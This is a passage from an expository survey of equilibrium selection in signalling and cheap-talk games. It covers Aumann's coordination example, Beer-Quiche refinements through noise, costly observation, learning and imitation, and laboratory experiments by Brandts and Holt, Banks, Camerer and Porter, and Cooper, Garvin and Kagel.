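| Own action | Payoff if the other plays risky | Payoff if the other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 9 | 0 |
| Safe | 8 | 7 |

Both players would like to settle on the risky action, but Aumann argued that talking would not help them. A player who intends to play safe gets 8 if the other plays risky and 7 if the other plays safe, so he too would promise to play risky. The other player therefore learns nothing from the promise and, if cautious, will ignore it.

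Demichelis and Weibull add a rule that specifies which actions are honest after each message. Players choose the option with the higher material payoff, and prefer the less dishonest option only if the payoffs are exactly equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The cost of lying is purely second-order, because any material gain, however small, outweighs it.

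The theorem concerns symmetric coordination games where each action is the only best reply to itself and one equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff than any other. For each action, the language must contain a message that promises it, and it must also contain a message that promises nothing. The only evolutionarily stable equilibrium outcome is then the payoff of the best equilibrium, with stability judged by material payoffs. In Aumann's game, that payoff is 9 for each player.

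The proof shows why a population that always plays safe cannot last:

1. Some message goes unused. Suppose instead that people sent every message. The one that promises nothing is always honest, and all messages in use bring the same material payoff, so the tie-breaker would eliminate every lie. But then someone who had promised to play risky would sometimes meet someone who had promised to play safe. He would have to keep his promise and get 0, when playing safe would bring 7.
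2. Reactions to the unused message drift. Nobody sends it, so a population that would have punished it can come to treat it like any other message.
3. A few newcomers send it and use it as a secret handshake. They play risky with one another and safe with everyone else. They get 7 against the majority, as the majority does, and 9 among themselves, so they spread.

Without the tie-breaker, the first step fails because people could send all the messages at random and ignore what they heard, which would leave newcomers no way to recognise one another.

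The theorem selects an outcome but does not make people honest. Everyone might say "I will play safe" and then play risky, playing safe only against someone who said anything else. Each gets 9, and a player who announced the truth would get at most 7. The reverse code in the two-state game survives for the same reason. If the two messages are free and literally mean "common" and "rare", but everyone uses them the wrong way round, a sender who told the truth would get 0 instead of 1. A preference for honesty that only breaks ties would therefore not change the sender's message.

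The result also depends on both players being able to send messages. When chance picks only one of them to send a message, Demichelis and Weibull find that the stable outcome is the sender's favourite, provided it is a strict equilibrium and no other pair of actions gives the sender as high a payoff. In one of their games, the players can coordinate on an outcome that gives the sender 3 and the receiver 1, or on one that gives them 2 and 6. Only the first is stable, although a player equally likely to have either role would average 2 from it and 4 from the second. Newcomers who wanted the second outcome could identify themselves when sending a message, but could not tell whether the receiver was one of them.

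Heller (2014) raises a more basic objection in a comment with the same main title, *Language, Meaning, and Games*. He replaces the tie-breaker with an ordinary lying cost that players weigh against their other payoffs, and lets it become very small. The theorem then fails. In his example, two players each choose one of three actions. If they choose the same one, each gets 3, 2 or 1, depending on the action, and otherwise they get nothing. There are four messages, one for each action and one that promises nothing. In the game without lying costs, players send each message a quarter of the time, play the action worth 1 if their messages match, and play the action worth 2 otherwise. They average 1.75 instead of 3. This strategy is evolutionarily stable because players who favour the same message match more often when they meet, and they get less when they match.

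Suppose each lie costs 0.01. Players adjust how often they send each message until the differences in lying costs balance out. They send the message that promises nothing about 25.5% of the time and the promise of the best action, which is always a lie, about 24.5% of the time. They still use every message, and each gives the sender a payoff of about 1.745, so no unused message is available for a secret handshake. This adjustment is impossible under Demichelis and Weibull's preferences, because no material gain, however small, makes a player indifferent to lying.

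Heller's objection matters most in games with three or more actions. Earlier work had shown that in games with two actions and many available messages, only nearly efficient outcomes are evolutionarily stable, even when messages cost nothing.

He also shows that the theorem does not depend on honesty. If one of two messages were slightly harder to pronounce, and players cared about this only to break ties, no equilibrium could use both messages and inefficient outcomes would again be unstable. In evolutionary models, payoffs usually stand for reproductive success, so one advantage can be traded off against another. Heller accepts a strict ranking in such models only as an approximation to a case where one consideration matters far more than another, and in these games the approximation gives a different result from the case it approximates.

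## Deriving the receiver's reaction from noise, costly observation and learning

Refinements such as the intuitive criterion and D1 restrict what the receiver can believe about a message that nobody sends. Another approach changes the game slightly, so that the receiver occasionally sees an unexpected breakfast or has to decide beforehand whether to look out for one. His reaction then follows from Bayes' rule and his own payoffs.

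The simplest such change is to add noise. Wolitzky credits the idea to papers by Matthews and Mirman in 1983 and by Carlsson and Dasgupta in 1997. Suppose the receiver mistakes one breakfast for the other once in a thousand times. If both types eat quiche, everyone he takes for a beer drinker actually ate quiche, and one in ten of them is a wimp. He has no reason to duel them, so surly senders switch to beer.

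When the receiver sometimes misreads what the sender had for breakfast, the beer outcome approximately survives, through the same adjustment as when senders make mistakes. About 0.8% of wimps eat quiche, and the receiver duels about half of the people he takes for quiche eaters. But with noise we don't need to ask which type makes more mistakes, because the receiver misreads both types equally often.

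### Paying to see the breakfast

Denti (2021), in *Costly monitoring in signaling games*, supposes that the receiver has to pay to find out what the sender had for breakfast, perhaps by bribing the sender's roommate or hiring a private investigator. The receiver chooses an investigation before he knows anything about the breakfast. He then gets a report, which may be unreliable, and decides whether to duel.

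Denti assumes that if an investigation is available, so is every less informative version of it, and that a strictly more informative investigation always costs strictly more, though the difference can be tiny. The ordinary game violates the second assumption because the receiver saves nothing by ignoring the breakfast.

The receiver therefore never pays for a report that he would get only after a breakfast nobody eats. Suppose everyone eats quiche, and the receiver has hired an investigator who will telephone only if he sees beer. The investigator never calls, so the receiver could cancel the arrangement and save the fee without changing his duels. So in equilibrium, any report that the receiver could get after a deviation is one he also sometimes gets when nobody deviates.

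The receiver is therefore never surprised, and Bayes' rule gives him a belief after every report he could receive. Denti proves that Nash equilibrium then has the same outcomes as any refinement that restricts beliefs about unexpected events.

### Why surly senders always drink beer

In the ordinary game, a threat to duel beer drinkers costs the receiver nothing if nobody drinks beer. Once he has to pay to detect beer, he keeps up the threat only if he sometimes has occasion to carry it out. Denti shows that this rules out the quiche outcome, for any cost that meets the two assumptions and any investigation that is only about the breakfast. Suppose that some surly senders eat quiche:

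1. These senders give up the breakfast they like, so a duel must be more likely after beer than after quiche. In the original game, the difference must be at least one half.
2. Wimps like quiche and face the same risks, so all of them eat quiche.
3. Since the receiver would sometimes duel a beer drinker, at least one of his possible reports leads to a duel. He must get that report some of the time in equilibrium, so some duels take place.
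4. Wimps always choose quiche, the safer breakfast. Surly senders choose either quiche or beer, so on average they run at least as high a risk of a duel as wimps do. Wimps therefore make up at most one in ten of the people the receiver fights.
5. The receiver gains from a duel only if his opponent is at least as likely to be a wimp as not. He would do better to ignore the report, so he would not duel, which contradicts step 3.

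Surly senders therefore always drink beer. The argument does not depend on a wimp being sure of getting 3 points from quiche, so Stiglitz's objection does not apply.

The size of the message preferences does not matter either. Step 1 needs only that surly senders like beer, and step 2 only that they like it more than wimps do. D1 rejects the quiche outcome under the same conditions. Costly observation therefore also rejects the quiche outcome when both types like beer, the surly sender by 0.02 and the wimp by 0.01, although the intuitive criterion allows it.

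If the wimp prefers beer by 0.02 and the surly sender prefers it by 0.01, the quiche outcome survives approximately, much as it does when senders order beer by accident. In this case a few wimps order beer deliberately, which gives the receiver a reason to acquire a little costly information.

### Why the beer outcome survives only approximately

The two types cannot both always drink beer in equilibrium either. If they did, the receiver would already know what everyone had for breakfast and would not lower its payoff by looking. Wimps would then switch to quiche, which they prefer, because the receiver would not see it.

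Two kinds of equilibrium remain. If the cost of looking is high, the receiver never looks and never duels, and both types have their favourite breakfast. If it is lower, surly senders drink beer and wimps randomise between beer and quiche. For example, suppose the receiver can either see the breakfast perfectly at a cost *c* or not see it at all. For *c* below 0.1, he looks half the time and each wimp eats quiche with probability 10*c*.

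These figures follow from two indifference conditions. The receiver gains from looking only when he sees a wimp eating quiche, whom he can then fight for a gain of 1. If a fraction *x* of wimps eat quiche, he gains 0.1*x* on average by looking, so he is indifferent about looking when *x* is 10*c*. A wimp gains 1 by eating quiche and loses 2 if the receiver looks, so he is indifferent between beer and quiche when the receiver looks half the time.

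| Cost of looking | Wimps who eat quiche | How often the receiver looks | Wimp's payoff | Receiver's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | All | Never | 3 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 50% | Half the time | 2 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 10% | Half the time | 2 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1% | Half the time | 2 | 0.9 |

As the cost of looking falls towards zero, the share of wimps who eat quiche must also fall. Otherwise the receiver would always look, and wimps would give up quiche. The outcomes therefore approach the one in which both types drink beer. The receiver gains nothing from cheaper information, because wimps eat quiche just often enough to make looking worth the cost.

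With other message preferences, the receiver looks with probability |v_w|/*D*, but the share of wimps who eat quiche stays at 10*c*. If wimps prefer quiche by only 0.01, he looks one time in 200. Smaller message preferences make him look less often but do not require a lower observation cost.

Denti's version also allows unreliable investigations. In one equilibrium, 1% of wimps eat quiche, and the receiver, acting on his information, duels about 50% of quiche eaters and 0.01% of beer drinkers. Out of a million senders, he would duel about 500 quiche-eating wimps, 10 beer-drinking wimps and 90 surly senders. About 85% of the people he duels are wimps, so acting on the information is worthwhile.

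The same method works when wimps are in the majority. Suppose a quarter of senders are surly, and the receiver can look at a cost of 0.01. He now duels anyone whose breakfast he does not see, and he looks half the time, sparing the sender if he sees beer. Looking gains him 0.25 from sparing surly senders, minus 0.75 times the fraction of wimps who drink beer. This equals the cost when 32% of wimps drink beer. With free observation a third of them do, so the cost changes the semi-separating outcome very little.

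Bearman proves more generally that if a pooling equilibrium has a nonzero index, there is an equilibrium close to it whenever the cost of observation is small enough. The beer outcome, with index +1, therefore survives. The theorem does not imply that an outcome with index 0 must disappear. The quiche outcome, which has index 0, does disappear, but Denti gives an example of an index-0 outcome that survives.

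### Where costly observation disagrees with the intuitive criterion

In Denti's example, the sender is a high or a low type with equal probability and goes left or right. The receiver then chooses up or down. The sender's payoffs are these:

| Type | Left, then up | Left, then down | Right, then up | Right, then down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The receiver wants to choose up if a high type has gone right, and down otherwise. In one equilibrium, the high type goes right and the low type goes left. In the other, both types go left and the receiver always chooses down, because he would assume that anyone who went right was a low type.

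The intuitive criterion rejects the second equilibrium, since a low type loses by going right whatever the receiver does, but costly observation does not. A receiver who expects everyone to go left chooses down without looking, so a high type who goes right gets 0 instead of 1. The pooling outcome has index 0, because the separating equilibrium is strict and has index +1, and the indices must sum to +1.

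The two games differ in what the receiver does if he learns nothing. In this example, his usual response already deters the high type from going right. In Beer-Quiche his usual response is to leave people alone, so he can deter beer drinkers only by finding out who they are.

The same reasoning applies to pooling in Spence's education model. If no worker gets any education, an employer who has to pay to check it will not check, and he pays everyone the average wage. An able worker who studied would bear the cost and earn no more. Pooling without education is therefore an equilibrium whenever checking has a positive cost, even though the intuitive criterion rejects it when checking is free.

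In other games, costly observation rules out more equilibria than the intuitive criterion does. Denti uses an example from Banks and Sobel in which a defendant offers to settle a lawsuit for 3 or 5, and the plaintiff accepts or goes to trial. Nine defendants in ten are innocent. A trial costs a guilty defendant 11 and an innocent one 6. The plaintiff gets 5 at trial from a guilty defendant and nothing from an innocent one.

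In one equilibrium, all defendants offer 5 because the plaintiff would assume that anyone offering 3 was guilty and refuse. The intuitive criterion allows this equilibrium, since both types would gain if the plaintiff accepted 3. But an innocent defendant would offer 3 if the risk of refusal were below two thirds, and a guilty one only if it were at most a quarter.

Suppose now that the plaintiff has to pay to learn the offer. He pays to detect low offers only if he sometimes gets one from a guilty defendant. But if guilty defendants are willing to offer 3, all innocent ones strictly prefer to. The equilibrium in which nearly everyone offers 5 therefore does not survive, but the one in which everyone offers 3 does. Denti shows that neither the intuitive criterion nor divinity is always stricter than the requirement that an outcome survive small costs of observation.

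### Patient senders who experiment

Costly observation explains the receiver's reaction but still assumes that the players have reached an equilibrium. Fudenberg and He ask what players would learn to do if they started without knowing how others behave.

The model has very large populations of senders and receivers, who meet at random in every round. Each sender is surly or a wimp for life. Some players leave after each round and newcomers replace them, so overall behaviour can stay constant while individuals keep learning. A sender sees only the response to the breakfast he chose, and a receiver learns the sender's type after each meeting. Everyone believes the other population's behaviour is fixed but unknown.

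A newcomer may try beer even if he expects it to go badly, because what he learns could help him in later rounds. Suppose a surly sender knows that quiche is safe, and thinks there is a 90% chance that receivers always duel beer drinkers and a 10% chance that they never do. He can find out which is true by ordering beer once. If there is a duel, he gets 1 instead of 2 in that round and goes back to quiche. If there is no duel, he gets 3 instead of 2 from then on. With the original game's payoffs, trying beer is worthwhile if his horizon, adjusted for impatience and the chance that he will leave, is at least nine rounds.

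If he prefers beer by only 0.01, a duel lowers his payoff by 1.99 in the trial round, and a good result raises it by only 0.01 per round. He then needs a horizon of about 1,800 rounds for the trial to be worthwhile. Fudenberg and He's results hold in the limit, as lifetimes become very long and players very patient, so they apply to any positive preference. But the smaller the preference, the more patient players must be before any of them will try an unusual breakfast.

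### Type compatibility

The argument depends on which type of sender experiments more with beer. In Fudenberg and He's terms, beer is more *type-compatible* with surly senders than with wimps if v_s > v_w. This means that whenever receivers' behaviour makes beer at least as good as quiche for a wimp, a surly sender strictly prefers beer.

The definition concerns a single round, but the comparison also holds for experiments. A sender deciding which message to try faces a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. The best policy is to calculate the Gittins index of each option and choose the option with the highest. The index is the highest average payoff per round that the gambler can expect from playing one machine and stopping when he likes, with later rounds counting for less.

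Fudenberg and He show that this average equals the payoff from a single round against some mixture of responses that does not depend on the sender's type. They can therefore apply the single-round comparison to the index. If a surly sender and a wimp have the same beliefs and patience, and beer has the highest index for the wimp, it also has the highest index for the surly sender.

Two senders who start with the same beliefs soon have different experiences because they choose different breakfasts. To compare them, Fudenberg and He imagine that each sender has two ordered lists of responses fixed in advance, one for his beers and one for his quiches. If a surly sender and a wimp have the same lists, the surly sender reaches each successive beer no later than the wimp does. This holds for every pair of lists, so surly senders as a group drink beer at least as often as wimps.

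The quiche outcome then fails in three steps:

1. Surly senders try beer many times when they are young, because beer without a duel would give them 3 and they are getting only 2 from quiche. Wimps try it no more often.
2. Receivers who live long enough meet a good number of beer drinkers. They learn that wimps are no more common among them than in the population, which is one in ten.
3. Most receivers therefore leave beer drinkers alone. Surly senders discover this and stay with beer.

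A sender can drink beer many times and still do so in only a tiny fraction of rounds. Suppose people play 10,000 rounds each, and every surly sender drinks beer in 50 of them. That is 0.5% of surly senders' breakfasts, so an observer would conclude that everyone eats quiche. Yet over a lifetime, a receiver meets about 45 surly beer drinkers and at most about 5 wimps with beer.

Fudenberg and He also simplify the model to three players who never leave, in a game where a high or low type either stays out or goes in. The receiver starts with the perverse belief that the low type goes in three quarters of the time and the high type a quarter of the time. If the senders are slightly pessimistic and care only about the current round, both stay out and never learn anything. If each round counts for at least 92% as much as the one before, the high type goes in often enough to change the receiver's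 belief, and eventually goes in every time.

The main theorem is that, after an unexpected message, receivers' odds on the less compatible type cannot rise above the prior odds, provided that the more compatible type could gain from sending it. This condition is similar to divinity, and it is enough to reject the quiche outcome when there are nine surly senders for every wimp. A further theorem shows that in equilibria without randomisation, apart from exceptional payoffs, receivers must give probability zero to any type for which the message is equilibrium-dominated, as the intuitive criterion requires.

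These results assume that lifetimes grow long first and patience increases afterwards, so that most people have finished experimenting and play what they have found to be best. Fudenberg and He do not know whether the results hold if patience increases first. The results also assume that eating quiche teaches a sender nothing about how receivers treat beer drinkers.

Players in this model do not know each other's payoffs, but the intuitive criterion requires the receiver to work out what each type could gain. A companion paper by Fudenberg and He, *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017), lets players rule out strategies that would never benefit an opponent. A sender then has no reason to test a message in the hope of a response that no receiver would want to give.

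### Justified communication equilibrium

Clark and Fudenberg's justified communication equilibrium also comes from a model in which large populations of long-lived senders and receivers learn by playing. Wolitzky explains that it is the "never a weak best response" test with a larger set of possible responses.

The original test considers only responses that a receiver could choose under a single belief about who sent the message. In a population, though, receivers may hold different beliefs because they have had different experiences. Suppose a receiver can fight, walk away or offer friendship, and walking away is best when he is unsure. No single belief would lead him to choose fighting and friendship with equal probability. But a sender could still face those odds if half the receivers were convinced that he was a wimp and the other half that he was surly. Justified communication equilibrium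 allows for such mixtures.

This also makes D1's reasoning about small preferences easier to accept. With preferences for beer of 0.02 and 0.01, D1 relies on a duel rate between 0.5% and 1%, which a single receiver would rarely choose. In a population, that rate arises if between 0.5% and 1% of receivers believe that beer drinkers are mostly wimps.

Justified communication equilibrium is at least as strict as the intuitive criterion. It gives the same outcomes as D1 and "never a weak best response" when all types have the same preferences over the receiver's responses to each message. This is true in Beer-Quiche, so the conditions on small preferences are again the same as under D1.

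Wolitzky points out that these learning models avoid Stiglitz's objection because senders actually send the unexpected messages while learning. Receivers learn from experience who sends them, and do not have to decide what a deviating sender's speech would imply.

### Imitation in small populations

The players in these learning models still revise beliefs correctly and plan their experiments. Veller and Hayward (2018), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, assume only that people tend to copy those who do well. Their model has one population of senders and one of receivers, both of size *N*. A sender's plan specifies a breakfast for each type, and a receiver's plan specifies a response to each breakfast.

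In each generation, players copy the plans of others in their own population, and they tend to copy plans with higher average payoffs. Occasionally someone adopts a plan at random, which Veller and Hayward call a mutation. Mutations are so rare that a new plan either takes over its population or dies out before the next one appears, so nearly all the time all senders share one plan and all receivers share one plan. With four plans on each side there are 16 such states, and the model gives the long-run share of time that the populations spend in each.

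The beer outcome is the most common state only when each population has more than about 20 members. In smaller populations, the most common state is one where each type has its favourite breakfast and receivers duel quiche eaters, which is not an equilibrium. The quiche outcome is rare at every population size.

The populations leave the beer outcome because the threat to duel quiche eaters has no effect on payoffs while everyone drinks beer, so receivers who never duel can take over by chance. Senders then tend to switch to their favourite breakfasts, receivers go back to duelling quiche eaters, and senders return to beer. Each of these last three changes raises the average payoff of the players who make it by only 0.1.

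The quiche outcome starts to break down in the same way, when receivers drift into never duelling. But senders who have their favourite breakfasts then average 3 instead of 2.1, a gain of 0.9, compared with the 0.1 that drives each change in the cycle. They would lose that 0.9 by going back, so in a population of any size this almost never happens.

Veller and Hayward rank the states in words and show their exact frequencies only in a graph, but one can calculate the share of time spent in each state from their formulas. The table gives these shares for the selection strength they use, with mutations equally common in both populations. At these population sizes, the populations spend almost no time in the other 12 states.

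| Senders' plan | Receivers' plan | Share of time, 100 in each population | Share of time, 1,000 in each population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types drink beer | Duel after quiche | 47% | 87% |
| Each type has its favourite | Duel after quiche | 20% | 4% |
| Each type has its favourite | Never duel | 16% | 4% |
| Both types drink beer | Never duel | 16% | 4% |

Even with 100 players on each side, the populations are in the beer outcome less than half the time. Population size matters because copying is partly random. In a population of 10, a single new plan takes over about 11% of the time if its payoff is 0.1 higher than the current plan's, and about 9% of the time if its payoff is 0.1 lower. In a population of 100, the figures are 2.3% and 0.3%.

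These are shares over a very long run. By Veller and Hayward's rule of thumb, the calculation applies to two populations of 100 only if fewer than one player in 400,000 mutates per generation. At that rate, a new plan would appear about once in 2,000 generations, and most new plans would die out.

Much smaller message preferences would leave even more to chance. If each type preferred its favourite breakfast by 0.01 instead of 1, senders who left the quiche outcome after receivers had stopped duelling would gain only 0.009 on average. In a population of 100, a switch to their plan would be only about 1.2 times as likely as the reverse switch. The population would need more than 500 members before the ratio reached 2.7. Imitation can therefore select the beer outcome even when message preferences are small, but only in populations large enough for small payoff differences to outweigh chance.

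Models of imitation do not always favour the outcome that the intuitive criterion selects. In Spence's education game, Wagner found that both of the processes he studied often ended with nobody getting any education. But he gives employers only two plans: pay everyone the average wage, or treat education as a perfectly honest signal. An employer's payoff falls with the square of the gap between a worker's wage and ability. If nobody studies, the second plan pays everyone the wage that suits the less able, and its squared errors are larger on average than those of the first. It therefore cannot spread without lowering employers' payoffs, whereas a change of threat in Beer-Quiche can spread without lowering the receiver's payoff.

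A third plan would pay the average wage to workers without education and the top wage to those with it. As long as nobody studied, employers using this plan would do as well as those paying everyone the average, so it could spread by drift. Suppose half the workers have ability 1 and half have ability 2, and that 0.6 units of education cost the less able 0.6 and the more able 0.3. Once enough employers used the third plan, a more able worker could earn 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 by studying, against 1.5 without education. A less able worker would get only 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 by studying, so only the more able would start to leave the pool.

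## Laboratory tests

Experimenters pay people to play these games and compare their choices with the equilibria that the refinements select. The original Beer-Quiche payoffs are of little use for testing the intuitive criterion, because a much cruder process of adjustment leads to the same outcome. If senders at first think a duel equally likely after either breakfast, each type chooses its favourite. Receivers learn that quiche eaters are wimps and duel them, so wimps switch to beer. Everyone ends up drinking beer without anyone reasoning about what an unexpected order would reveal. To separate such reasoning from adjustment, an experimenter needs a game in which naive first choices lead away from the outcome the criterion selects.

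### Two games that differ only after a duel

Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt reported a laboratory game of this kind in the *American Economic Review* in 1992. A Japanese review of signalling experiments, *シグナリング・ゲーム実験における均衡と均衡化* (Suehiro 末廣, 2007), gives the payoffs and the early rounds of play. Brandts and Holt used Spence's setting, in which a worker chooses whether to get an education and an employer then offers a managerial or a routine job. In Beer-Quiche terms, able workers are surly senders, education is beer, and a routine job is a duel. Two thirds of the senders are surly.

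The table shows the sender's payoffs in two of their games. The receiver gets 75 for a wrong decision in either game, and for a right one he gets 125 in the first game and 175 in the second. He therefore duels if the sender is more likely than not to be a wimp.

| Sender's type | Breakfast | First game, duel | First game, no duel | Second game, duel | Second game, no duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
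| Surly | Beer | 60 | 140 | 10 | 190 |
| Surly | Quiche | 20 | 120 | 100 | 160 |
| Wimp | Beer | 20 | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Wimp | Quiche | 60 | 140 | 10 | 190 |

(The surly sender's 100 in the second game is an inference from the symmetry of the other entries. Suehiro's table repeats the neighbouring 160 there, apparently by mistake.)

Both games have a beer outcome and a quiche outcome, and the intuitive criterion rejects the quiche outcome. If there is no duel, a surly sender gains 20 or 30 by choosing beer over quiche, depending on the game, and a wimp loses 40 or 30. The criterion depends only on these differences, not on the payoffs after a duel.

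Those payoffs do matter to a sender who has no idea what the receiver will do. If there is a 50% chance of a duel after either breakfast, a surly sender in the first game expects 100 from beer and 70 from quiche, and a wimp expects 60 from beer and 100 from quiche. In the second game, each type does very badly if its favourite breakfast leads to a duel. The surly sender expects 100 from beer and 130 from quiche, while the wimp expects 130 from beer and 100 from quiche. Naive senders would therefore separate in both games, but in the second the surly senders would choose quiche and the wimps would choose beer.

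Subjects met a new random partner each round, for 8 rounds in the first game or 12 in the second. Brandts and Holt ran two sessions of each game, with 12 subjects per session in the second. Suehiro gives 8 subjects per session for the first game, which would make 16 in total, but his counts imply 32.

In the first four rounds of the first game, all 40 surly senders drank beer and 19 of 24 wimps ate quiche. Receivers left 44 of the 45 beer drinkers alone and duelled 14 of the 19 quiche eaters. At those rates a wimp would average 98 by drinking beer and 81 by eating quiche, so wimps had good reason to switch, and play settled quickly on the beer outcome.

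Early play was more mixed in the second game. In the first six rounds, 31 of 51 surly senders ate quiche, and 11 of 21 wimps drank beer. Receivers left 35 of 41 quiche eaters alone and duelled 17 of 31 beer drinkers. Given these responses, quiche earned a surly sender about 60 points more than beer on average, and a wimp about 37 more. By the last six rounds, only 16 of 72 senders drank beer, and quiche without a duel, the outcome that the criterion rejects, made up just over two thirds of all plays.

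Receivers in the second game duelled beer drinkers more often than the evidence warranted. Only 11 of the 31 early beer drinkers were wimps, so a receiver who knew that figure would not have duelled them. In the later rounds 9 of the 16 were wimps, and duelling had become the right response. The threat of a duel, which kept surly senders away from beer, therefore arose before duelling was justified.

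Brandts and Holt concluded that a theory of which equilibrium people reach should rest on "properties of the adjustment process". Their follow-up, *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993), tested two kinds of game. One had a sequential equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium that was not sequential. The other had two sequential equilibria, only one of which satisfied the intuitive criterion. In both kinds, changing the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria altered early play. Subjects reached the less refined equilibrium more often under some payoffs and the more refined one more often under others. An experimenter can therefore steer subjects toward either equilibrium, even though the refinements select the same one throughout.

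### Stronger refinements, one game at a time

Banks, Camerer and Porter designed six games for *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (a 1990 working paper, published in a journal in 1994). Each game has two pooling equilibria, one of which passes a stricter refinement than the other, and the stricter refinement becomes stronger from game to game. They also included two games with a single equilibrium as a check.

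The experiment had 13 sessions, with students at three American universities and technical staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Six people took part in each session. They formed three random, anonymous pairs in every period, and usually played a game for ten periods before moving to the next game. The sender had two equally likely types and three messages, and the receiver had three responses. A point was worth 25 cents. The table gives the results for periods 6 to 10.

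| Refinements compared | More refined outcome | Less refined outcome | Neither | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential against Nash | 73% | 22% | 5% | 60 |
| Intuitive against sequential | 68% | 3% | 29% | 90 |
| Divine against intuitive | 43% | 10% | 47% | 60 |
| Universally divine against divine | 37% | 32% | 31% | 75 |
| Never a weak best response against universally divine | 20% | 43% | 37% | 60 |
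| Stable against never a weak best response | 56% | 6% | 38% | 150 |

The second row looks like strong support for the intuitive criterion. As in Beer-Quiche, one type gets 3 in the rejected equilibrium and 2 in the accepted one, and the other type gets the reverse. Receivers average 3 in the rejected equilibrium and 2 in the accepted one, so their own payoffs gave them no reason to favour the accepted one. Subjects still hardly ever played the rejected equilibrium, and in a twenty-period session, every play in the last ten periods was at the accepted one.

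But adjustment leads to the same outcome. If all three responses are equally likely, the counterpart of the surly sender does best with the message that the criterion favours, and the counterpart of the wimp does best with a third message that belongs to neither equilibrium. A receiver who recognises the wimp by that message gives him 1 point, but he can get 2 by copying the surly type. In the later periods, 90% of the surly types and half of the wimps sent the favoured message. Receivers chose the response that gives a wimp 2 points on 63 of the 65 occasions when they saw that message, and the response that gives him 1 point on 21 of the 25 occasions when they saw another. The wimps were still moving towards the outcome that the criterion accepts.

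The lower rows are harder to reconcile with any theory of refinement. The refinements are nested, so an outcome that passes a stronger one also passes the weaker ones, and the more refined outcome in every row is the strategically stable one. If stability guided people, they would have favoured that outcome in every game. Instead, they played it about two thirds of the time in the first two games, a third of the time in the next three and 56% of the time in the last. Banks and colleagues attributed most departures from equilibrium to senders, who tended to send the message from whichever equilibrium was better for their own type, and so separated where the theory predicts pooling. When several simple rules of thumb, including treating all responses as equally likely, agreed on a message, more than 80% of senders sent it.

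Like D1, divinity, universal divinity and "never a weak best response" compare how much risk each type would run. The evidence that people make such comparisons is weak. In the test of divinity, the equilibrium that the rule selects was more common than the other, but nearly half of the plays were at neither. In the test of universal divinity, the two equilibria were almost equally common. In the test of "never a weak best response", most of the subjects who reached an equilibrium reached the one that the rule rejects.

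### Pricing to keep out a rival

Cooper, Garvin and Kagel studied limit pricing in 1997, in which an established firm charges a low price to persuade a potential rival that its costs are low. The firm has low or high costs with equal probability and chooses one of seven prices. The rival sees the price and decides whether to enter. It gets 250 for staying out, 300 for entering against a high-cost firm and 74 for entering against a low-cost one, so it enters only if the firm has high costs with probability above 78%. Suehiro lists the established firm's payoffs:

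| Price | Low-cost firm, entry | Low-cost firm, no entry | High-cost firm, entry | High-cost firm, no entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 250 | 542 | 150 | 426 |
| 2 | 276 | 568 | 168 | 444 |
| 3 | 330 | 606 | 150 | 426 |
| 4 | 352 | 628 | 132 | 408 |
| 5 | 334 | 610 | 56 | 182 |
| 6 | 316 | 592 | −188 | −38 |
| 7 (lowest) | 213 | 486 | −292 | −126 |

The game has seven equilibria. In five, both types of firm pool on the same price, from 1 to 5. In the other two, they separate, with the high-cost firm choosing 2 and the low-cost firm choosing 6 or 7. Three equilibria satisfy the intuitive criterion: pooling at 4, pooling at 5, and separation with the low-cost firm at 6.

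Small payoff differences eliminate pooling at 3. A low-cost firm gains 22 by moving from 3 to 4 without provoking entry, and a high-cost firm loses 18, while entry would reduce either firm's payoff by 276. These differences are 8% and 7% of the loss from entry, whereas the breakfast preference in the original Beer-Quiche game is 50% of the loss from a duel. Subjects ended up pooling at 4, but their play in the early rounds suggests that they got there without using the reasoning behind the criterion.

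In each session, the experimenters paired 12 subjects at random for 36 rounds. Firms began by choosing price 2 if their costs were high and 4 if they were low, which is best for a firm that thinks entry is equally likely after any price. In the first 12 rounds, rivals entered after price 2 in 73% of cases in the first session and 42% in the second. After price 4, they entered in 8% and 20%. At these rates, a high-cost firm would gain an average of about 143 points by moving from 2 to 4 in the first session, but only about 25 in the second. Faint signs of this move appeared in rounds 13 to 24 of the first session, but not until rounds 25 to 36 of the second.

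It was slow in both. In the last 12 rounds, only about half of the high-cost firms chose price 4. Cooper, Garvin and Kagel brought back 12 of the subjects for another 36 rounds, and the share passed two thirds after about 48 rounds in total.

A second version of the experiment changed the rival's payoffs so that a rival who learned nothing from the price would enter. Pooling therefore no longer deterred entry, and the only equilibria were the two in which the types separate. High-cost firms again began by moving from 2 to 4 (higher numbers mean lower prices), and rivals started to enter at 4. Low-cost firms then cut their price to 6, which high-cost firms could not profitably copy. After 72 rounds low-cost firms chose 6 in 81% of cases, but high-cost firms had gone back to 2 in only half. Only the separating equilibrium at 6 passes the criterion. It is also the first that a low-cost firm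 reaches when it cuts its price step by step.

According to Kübler et al. (2008), who ran an experiment on Spence's education model, Cooper and his co-authors thought that experiments had "raised serious doubts about the validity of equilibrium refinements". Their own data do not contradict the criterion, since play always moved towards an equilibrium that passes it. But three outcomes passed the criterion in the first version, and the firms' starting point determined which one play reached.

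### Reasoning or adjustment

The second Brandts-Holt game is the clearest evidence against the view that players reason about deviations, because the naive first choices prevailed where they conflicted with the criterion. The adjustment story also accounts for the order of events in the other games, with separation first and imitation afterwards, but it is less accurate about speed. Anderson and Camerer (2000), in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Sender-Receiver Signaling Games*, fitted several learning models to Brandts and Holt's raw data. A model based on Brandts and Holt's explanation, in which players form beliefs from past play and respond to them, captured the direction in which people switched but did poorly on the rate. A mixed model, which gives weight both to the payoffs a choice actually brought and to those other choices would have brought, did better.

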